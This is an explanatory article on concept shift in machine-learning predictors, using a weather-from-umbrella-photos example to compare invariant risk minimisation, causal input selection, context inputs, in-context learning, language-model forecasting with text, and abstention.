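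Here $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment *e*. This problem is hard to solve directly because each environment requires its own search for the best classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train on an approximation:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

In this version Φ produces the whole prediction and *w* is a number that multiplies it. The penalty measures how quickly the loss would change if *w* moved away from 1. If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the predictor is not the best one there and is penalized. The setting λ controls the weight of the penalty, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary training.

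Consider a predictor that gives an 82% chance of rain when people carry umbrellas and 2.6% when they don't. These probabilities are correct on ordinary days, so the slope of the squared-error loss at *w* = 1 is zero. On protest days they are far too high. Multiplying them by *w* ≈ 0.26 would minimise the loss, and the penalty is about 0.82. A predictor that uses pressure and gives the correct 60% and 7% has no penalty in either environment.

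Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but they switched 25% of the labels at random, so a predictor that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
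|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM almost closed the gap between training and test accuracy. This shows that IRM can work when a misleading cue is stronger than the real one and comparing the training environments makes it possible to tell them apart. But the researchers designed the data to meet these conditions, and removing the colour worked better than IRM.

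### What the training data must reveal

If the record contains no protests, neither method can learn that umbrellas are a fragile signal. If all the data come from ordinary days, every set of signals passes the test of invariant causal prediction, and the method selects nothing. If the developers add a stormy month without protests, the chance of rain given both pressure and umbrellas is the same in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would still keep only pressure, because pressure alone also passes. IRM would keep umbrellas too, since they make the predictions more accurate and seem stable. Likewise, if colour had agreed with the label in 85% of images in both training environments of the digit experiment, nothing in the data would have led IRM to ignore it.

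Having one environment with protests may not be enough either. Suppose every protester brings one umbrella and one helmet, and nobody else wears a helmet. The number of umbrellas minus the number of helmets is then a stable sign of rain on both ordinary days and protest days, so IRM could rely on it. At a later protest where people bring umbrellas but no helmets, the predictor would forecast rain in dry weather. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) discusses failures of IRM.

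More environments help by ruling out such coincidences. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, stability in the training environments guarantees stability elsewhere if the environments are varied enough and there are more than

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

of them, where *d* is the number of inputs and *r* the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With ten inputs and five features, that means at least eight environments. Arjovsky and colleagues consider this pessimistic, because two or three were enough in their experiments. They have no such guarantee for nonlinear models, which include the neural networks that people use for images.

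### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) that ordinary training, with carefully chosen settings, roughly matches methods designed for new environments. Later researchers have often used their testing suite, DomainBed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) uses it to compare methods on four styles of image: art, clip art, product pictures and realistic images. With DomainBed's default settings, ordinary training averaged 60.6% accuracy and IRM 58.0%. Of ten specialised methods, including IRM, four did better than ordinary training (the best reached 62.5%), one matched it and five did worse.

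These results show that the specialised methods offer little general protection. But the results are a poor test of the umbrella problem, because concept shift is probably rarer in images that people label by looking at them. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves expect ordinary training to do well on such tasks.

Tables of data about people are a harder test. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted the inputs of 16 such datasets by whether they cause the outcome. In their tests, predictors that used all available inputs did better than predictors that used only the causal ones, in both the original and new environments, according to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025).

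Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight datasets from TableShift, Gardner and colleagues' collection of tasks. They used Nastl and Hardt's groups of inputs. The strictly causal group contains inputs with a well-established influence on the outcome, and the "arguably causal" group adds inputs that probably or possibly influence it. The table gives average accuracy in new environments.

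| Method | Strictly causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises error in the worst training environment) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx (penalises unequal errors across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal inputs came last with every method. The arguably causal ones beat the full set with three of the five methods, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Restricting the inputs also did not make accuracy more stable the way the theory would suggest. XGBoost lost 11.3 points between the old and new environments with strictly causal inputs, but only 8.2 with all inputs.

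One reply is that the "strictly causal" group need not include every cause, since Nastl and Hardt chose it conservatively and a dataset rarely records everything that influences an outcome. Peters and colleagues expect stability only from a complete set of direct causes and warn that it can fail when some are missing. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theory but good evidence against the practical advice to use only the inputs one is sure are causes.

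Another reply is that these datasets may contain few signals whose meaning changes, as it did with umbrellas. If the outcome still produces an effect in the same way in a new state, that effect remains useful there, and discarding it would lose accuracy for no benefit. The comparison covers only these particular shifts. A shift that reversed one of the non-causal signals could produce the opposite ranking, as it did with the coloured digits.

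IRM's low scores may also reflect failed training, in which case they are weak evidence about whether stable signals are worth having. The table averages five random choices of settings for each method, but even when Reddy and colleagues tuned three of the methods on five datasets, IRM reached only 65.5% in new environments, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary neural network. On a diabetes task, its accuracy varied by about 32 points between runs. On three other tasks, its accuracy was the same in every run to two decimal places, which suggests that it was predicting the same answer for everyone.

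Stability tests can find causes in real data to some extent. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) added such a test to a method that builds readable rules, and tried it on six TableShift datasets with Nastl and Hardt's groups. When each version chose ten inputs, the version with the test chose more known causes than the one without it on four datasets and tied on a fifth. However, its training data included the new environment, which a developer preparing for an unknown change would not have.

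### When a common cause is hidden

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training with all inputs to hidden confounders. A confounder is a variable that influences both the signals (X) and the outcome (Y). For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states and the data do not record them, P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can all change at once. There may then be no set of signals with a stable relation to the outcome.

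They demonstrate the problem with a simulation where Y rises with X inside every environment. A hidden variable, whose average differs between environments, shifts the data so that Y appears to fall as X rises when the environments are pooled. A regression on X alone learns the wrong direction, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO do much the same. The regression learns the right direction if it is also given summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its average. It predicts better still with an extra input that reflects the hidden variable, even though that input does not cause Y.

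This would explain why non-causal inputs help, since they may carry information about unrecorded causes. It also fits the Puerto Rico case, where adding English proficiency removed most of the income predictor's loss of accuracy.

The paper's mathematical argument is less convincing. It uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With E for the environment and Φ for the features, the following is always true:

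$$I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\Phi)=I(\Phi;E)-I(\Phi;E\mid Y)$$

Reddy and colleagues claim that, under hidden confounding, these terms drop out of the formula for how informative a predictor is. If so, a developer should focus on what the features reveal about the outcome within each environment. But for signals that cause the outcome, their proof assumes that the left side is at least zero and the right side is at most zero. Both can hold only if each side is zero, and nothing in the set-up ensures that. The proof for signals that are effects of the outcome has the same problem in reverse.

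They also estimate concept shift as I(Y;E|X), which cannot exceed one bit when the outcome is yes or no, yet seven of their eight estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13. These figures can't be correct, so they don't help show that hidden confounding is common in the datasets. The simulation and the accuracy comparison don't depend on these figures and remain reasonable evidence that a non-causal input can be useful when causes are missing.

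Stable signals can also help reinterpret fragile ones. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Eastwood and colleagues (2023), who use predictions from stable signals to adjust the unstable ones in a new environment without labels. In the umbrella example, umbrellas are normally up on 56% of low-pressure days and 11% of other days, but during protests the figures are 93% and 90%. Developers who trust the link between pressure and rain could see from this change that umbrellas had become a much weaker sign of rain, before anyone confirmed whether it had rained. The method requires that pressure affect umbrellas only through the weather it brings. On a medical dataset not designed for the purpose, ordinary training was still competitive with it.

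### The price on ordinary days

Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst result in any environment it might meet:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e} R^e(f)$$

By this standard the pressure rule is better, with a worst error of 15% against 73%. If the developers care about average error instead, the better rule depends on how often protests happen. Discarding umbrellas raises the error on ordinary days from 6% to 15%, because a predictor with both signals would make the same decisions as the umbrella rule on those days. The pressure rule has the lower average error only if protests fall on more than about 13% of days.

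IRM caused a similar loss of accuracy on the coloured digits. It was about 17 points less accurate than ordinary training in the environments it was trained on, and even the best possible predictor that ignored colour would have been 12 points less accurate there. That loss is worth accepting only if the link between colour and label is going to reverse.

If protests fall on 1% of days, replacing the umbrella rule with the pressure rule causes about 30 extra mistakes a year. The developers might accept that if a wrong forecast during a protest were especially harmful. Otherwise they would do better to keep using umbrellas and find a way to give the predictor data on when a protest is under way.

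## Giving the predictor information about its context

Developers who want to keep umbrellas as a signal can add an input that records whether a protest is under way. The predictor can then use umbrellas on ordinary days and air pressure during protests. A protest now changes how often each learned relationship applies, but not the relationships themselves. The table compares this combined rule with the two simpler ones.

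| Rule | Error on ordinary days | Error on protest days | Average, protests on 1% of days | Average, protests on 50% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas only | 6% | 73% | 6.7% | 39.5% |
| Pressure only | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Umbrellas on ordinary days, pressure during protests | 6% | 15% | 6.1% | 10.5% |

The combined rule depends on correct information about protests. Missing a protest is far worse than a false alarm, so the developers should switch to pressure on any day when they think a protest is more than about 13% likely. If police notices of planned marches covered only 80% of protest days, the error on protest days would still fall from 73% to about 27%.

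### Contexts that people can name

The developers first have to realise that protests matter. Comparing old and new photographs could show that umbrellas had become more common, but not why. Groh calls distribution shift "merely a symptom" for this reason. He calls the underlying change "context shift" and describes three sources of it: a different selection of cases, deliberate tampering with the inputs, and change over time.

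He suggests that developers and people who know the field look for relevant contexts by working through a list of questions. These cover what the task is, whom it is for, when, where and why it takes place, how people measure the result, and whether anyone is intervening in a way that could alter the signals or the labels. Other questions cover who appears in the data, who labelled them and what incentives shaped them. People may still miss a relevant context. Before 2014, for example, even a resident of Hong Kong might not have thought of protests when considering the weather program.

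Groh's best example concerns programs that diagnose skin disease from photographs. Facial analysis had already failed on dark skin, so experts had reason to expect that these programs would too. In one evaluation set, only 2.7% of people had the second-darkest of six skin types, and one person had the darkest. A more varied set of images later confirmed that such programs made more errors on dark skin. But Groh chose his examples knowing how they had turned out, and he does not test whether teams that ask his questions find the contexts that later cause trouble. The questions take little effort and are worth asking, but the resulting list may be incomplete.

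Recording the context also makes testing more informative. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) sorted photographs of 410 kinds of object into 12,868 sets by what else was in the picture, such as cats with a sink. In one test, they trained classifiers to tell cats on sofas and beds from dogs in various settings, then showed them dogs on shelves. The accuracy of ordinary training fell from 84% to 24% as the dogs' settings in training became less like a shelf. No method was consistently better at the largest shifts. This is not concept shift in the labels, because a dog's correct label is the same in any setting, but recording the settings lets a developer see which ones the training data lacked.

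### Inferring the context from recent inputs

Recent inputs may reveal the context even when nobody has recorded it. Suppose protest movements last for weeks and are under way 1% of the time. A photograph with umbrellas is about 4.1 times as likely during a protest as at other times. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a protest is 15% after two days in a row with umbrellas and 92% after five. This calculation needs no labels from the current protest, but the predictor needs labels from an earlier one to learn what umbrellas imply during protests.

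The calculation also treats the days as independent, but rain often lasts for several days. A wet week could produce the same five photographs, and the predictor would stop using umbrellas as a sign of rain while they were still a reliable one. More photographs from the same day would not help, because about 90% would show umbrellas whether it was a rainy ordinary day or a dry day of protest.

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, trained neural networks to make this kind of inference. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), repeatedly picks a training environment and draws a sequence of cases from it. The network predicts each outcome from the case's own input and the inputs that came before it:

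$$\hat{y}_i = h(x_i;\ x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training uses labels to correct the network's predictions, but the network never receives earlier labels as inputs, so it can work in a new environment where only unlabelled cases are available. It is a transformer, the design behind large language models, so it can pick out particular earlier inputs that help with the current one. Some older methods give the predictor only an average over the earlier inputs, which can hide differences between them.

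Gupta and colleagues prove that, for a training environment E, the context $C_t$ formed by *t* earlier inputs eventually becomes as useful as knowing the environment itself:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} H(Y\mid X, C_t) = H(Y\mid X, E)$$

Here H is the remaining entropy of the outcome. The proof assumes that the earlier inputs reveal everything about the environment that affects the prediction. That assumption fails in the raincoat city, where the photographs look the same as before.

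A second theorem covers new environments when the inputs with each label follow a normal distribution. Gupta and colleagues describe each training environment by how common each label is and by the centre and spread of that label's inputs, then add an imaginary twin of each environment with the two labels swapped. If a new environment is closer to one of the real environments than to any of the twins, some predictor of this kind can make the best possible predictions there. The condition is needed because an environment and its twin produce identical unlabelled inputs. The theorem does not show that training will find such a predictor.

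They tested ICRM on four image tasks. The table gives average accuracy in new environments by the number of unlabelled images the network had received from the environment.

| Task and new environment | Ordinary training | ICRM, no earlier images | ICRM, 25 images | ICRM, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Digits, new angles of rotation | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
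| Tumour detection, new hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Objects, new kinds of image damage | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

The handwriting result is good evidence that context helps. One person's 1 can look like another person's 7. Giving the network 25 unlabelled characters from the same writer raised accuracy by more than eight points. For the writer on whom the network did worst, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. When Gupta and colleagues trained the network on sequences that mixed different writers, accuracy with 100 images was only 80.9%, so the network evidently needed to learn how one writer's characters relate to each other.

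The largest gain in the table, on tumours, does not show that ICRM adapted to the new hospital. ICRM was already 23 points ahead of ordinary training before it had received any images from that hospital, and it became slightly less accurate once it had. Training on mixed sequences worked just as well. The same kind of network trained without sequences reached only 50.1%, so the network's design alone does not explain the gain either. Gupta and colleagues think that training on sequences led the network to extract better features from each image.

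### Describing a place in words

A short description of Puerto Rico might have helped the income predictor from California, which failed there for reasons that recent inputs could not have shown. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model's general knowledge can make up for missing variables. They turned each person's row of census data into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model converted these sentences into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents their meaning, and a small neural network used the embedding to make a prediction.

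They compared this approach with methods that use the original table, for every pair of American states in three tasks. The next table gives the share of pairs in which the embeddings did best. It counts only pairs where the best method led the second best by more than one percentage point.

| Task | Without further training | After further training on 32 labelled cases from the new state |
|---|---|---|
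| Income over $50,000 | 85% | 86% |
| Recent change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

Embeddings alone were not a reliable solution, since they lost in more than half of the insurance pairs. A few labels from the new state helped, especially where the old relationships no longer held. Even the version without further training used 32 labelled cases from the new state to choose its settings, so neither column shows results without any such labels.

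Zeng and colleagues also gave the network a second embedding, made from Wikipedia's description of the state's economy. On the insurance task, after further training, this raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 1.4 points on average and by 1.7 points on the 500 hardest pairs. A small gain is to be expected because each network learned from a single state. The description was the same for every training case, so the network could not learn how differences between descriptions relate to differences in insurance. Training on many states, each with its own description, would give it the chance to learn this.

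### Reading the context from text

A language model can also read about the context and make the forecast itself. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with 71 forecasting tasks in which the past numbers are not enough. In one task, the text says that a cash machine will be inaccessible for part of the forecast period, so withdrawals will drop to zero. In another, it says that the numbers are the output of solar panels, which produce nothing at night. The researchers wrote the texts by hand and, in some tasks, changed the numbers to match.

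The score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened, with extra weight on the period the text is about and a penalty for forecasts that break a stated limit. Lower scores are better. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model, scored 0.159 with the text, a 67.1% improvement over its score without the text. That figure overstates the text's value to most forecasters, because this model was poor at forecasting from numbers alone. The best purely numerical method scored 0.326, so switching from it to Llama with the text would have cut the score by about half.

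Other models gained less from the text, and some did worse with it. Williams and colleagues found that these models either ignored the text or made serious mistakes in using it. GPT-4o had the best average rank but a poor score of 0.274, because a few of its forecasts were wildly wrong. One of those failures came on a task whose text contained numbers in scientific notation. A user who looked only at average rank would miss the risk of such large errors.

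These models date from 2024. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, ran the same tasks on later ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model to explain how the text should affect the forecast before giving its numbers. Small models often got the explanation wrong, while models with at least 14 billion parameters usually got it right. But some of the strongest models explained the effect correctly and then failed to apply it to their forecasts, which the paper calls the "Execution Gap". In the umbrella example, such a model would explain that protesters use umbrellas as shields and still give an 82% chance of rain.

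The size of this gap depends on what counts as applying the explanation. Ashok and colleagues required the text to reduce the error by at least 50% in the period the text concerned, so smaller improvements counted as failures. They also found that giving models solved examples cut the error by more than 25%, even for frontier models. Asking a model to correct an existing numerical forecast, instead of making one from scratch, improved accuracy by up to 50%. Correcting a forecast suits models that are better at understanding text than at extrapolating numbers.

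In all these tasks the text was true and relevant. A deployed predictor would have to find such text among much that is false or irrelevant. Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dr-CiK* with 279 tasks in which an AI agent had to search a collection of documents for the context. Each task had about 12 documents with useful evidence and 25 distractors. Some distractors concerned the wrong place, period or quantity, while others described a past that did not match the recorded numbers. For the weather program, a distractor could be a report of a protest in another city, or of one that ended last month.

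When Tang and colleagues gave forecasting models the correct evidence, the forecasts improved substantially. But most of the agents that had to search for it found less than 5% of that evidence, and over 70% of their citations pointed to distractors. An agent picking at random from the documents written for its task would have cited distractors about two thirds of the time. Some forecasts were worse with the agents' findings than with no text. The researchers used language models to write the documents and deliberately included many distractors, so real searches may be easier. The results still suggest that finding the right context is currently a bigger obstacle than using it.

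Both kinds of failure increase errors in the umbrella example. A model that ignores a report of a local protest keeps using the umbrella rule and is wrong on 73% of days. If a model instead reads about a protest in another city and stops relying on umbrellas in its own city, it may predict dry weather every day, which raises its error rate from 6% to 20%.

Context descriptions written by a language model also need checking. According to *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026), they can look informative but add nothing new, be wrong, or be too hard for forecasting models to use. The paper proposes making each forecast with and without the text and discarding examples where the text increases the error. This produces cleaner training data, but it also removes examples from which a model could learn to ignore unhelpful text.

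Sometimes the context is visible in the picture. *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the model Qwen3-VL-8B received a photograph of someone on a beach at dusk with a large white umbrella. The model described the umbrella as "a photography reflector or diffuser, not a typical rain umbrella", and cited the light attached to it. The weather program needed this kind of judgement. However, this is a single anecdote, and one of the answer options mentioned a photo, which may have helped. The model also described the umbrella's handle as intact when it was plainly missing.

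### When the context is new

Suppose the developers have trained their predictor on ordinary days and protest days, and the city then holds a festival where people carry decorative umbrellas in any weather. The protest input correctly reads "no protest", so the predictor applies the ordinary rule and forecasts rain. It has no data from which to learn P(rain | umbrellas, festival), and a more accurate record of protests would not help.

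General knowledge can sometimes take the place of labelled festival days. If a model knows that people at the festival are equally likely to carry umbrellas whether or not it rains, then by Bayes' rule the probability of rain given umbrellas is just the base rate of 0.2. If rain makes people somewhat more likely to carry umbrellas, however, the right answer depends on how much more likely, and general knowledge rarely includes that number.

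A predictor could instead abstain, which usually means declining to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the umbrella predictor would never abstain, because its confidence is 82% for rain when it detects umbrellas and 97% for dry weather when it doesn't. With a threshold of 90%, it would abstain on every photograph with umbrellas. That would prevent wrong forecasts during a protest, but only because some people in the training data used umbrellas for shade. If hardly anyone had, its confidence would have been close to 100%, and it would still have forecast rain.

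Groh describes a real case of misplaced confidence. The largest collection of videos for training and testing deepfake detectors showed unknown actors making uncontroversial statements in plain surroundings. When he and his colleagues tried the leading detector on fake videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, it put the chance that they were fake at 2% and 8%, so no ordinary confidence threshold would have stopped it from answering. Groh acknowledges that two videos are only an anecdote. Hallberg Szabadváry's digit classifier had the same weakness. It remained as confident as before when every image was a letter, although the letters in that experiment were chosen to produce this effect.

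A model's confidence can even be higher when it is wrong. Deng and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-8B's step-by-step answers to 2,000 questions about images and found that the model was, on average, more uncertain about its choice of words in correct answers than in wrong ones. Sudden changes in uncertainty were more informative. In a separate sample of 1,228 answers, uncertainty jumped by an average of 0.245 at the first false statement, compared with 0.012 at random points in correct answers. These results are a reason to test an abstention rule before relying on it, but they do not show how well one would work after concept shift, because the questions did not involve a change of context and uncertainty about the next word is not the same as uncertainty about the answer. The studies of context in text and census data do not show this either, because they score models on every case and give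 no credit for declining to answer.

When a predictor abstains, someone else has to decide. Groh thinks combining predictions with human judgement may be the quickest way to avoid errors from context shift. He cites studies in which this helped historians restore and date ancient texts, moderators spot fake videos and general practitioners diagnose skin conditions, and several others in which a model's advice misled experts. People in these studies worked alongside a model rather than taking over the cases it declined, and Groh does not report how the combinations performed after a signal had changed its meaning.

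Handing a case to a person helps only if that person has information the predictor lacks. Someone abroad who saw a close-up of open umbrellas would probably also infer rain, but a resident who had heard about the march would not. The workload can also rise suddenly. With the 90% threshold, the predictor would hand over 22% of photographs on ordinary days and 91% during a protest, so a team that could handle the usual number would fall behind when it was most needed.

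Groh's simplest recommendation is that developers state the contexts in which they have evaluated a model and those in which its performance is unknown. This does not depend on the model's confidence. If the weather program came with a note that its developers had tested it only on ordinary days, its operators could stop using its forecasts on the morning of a march.
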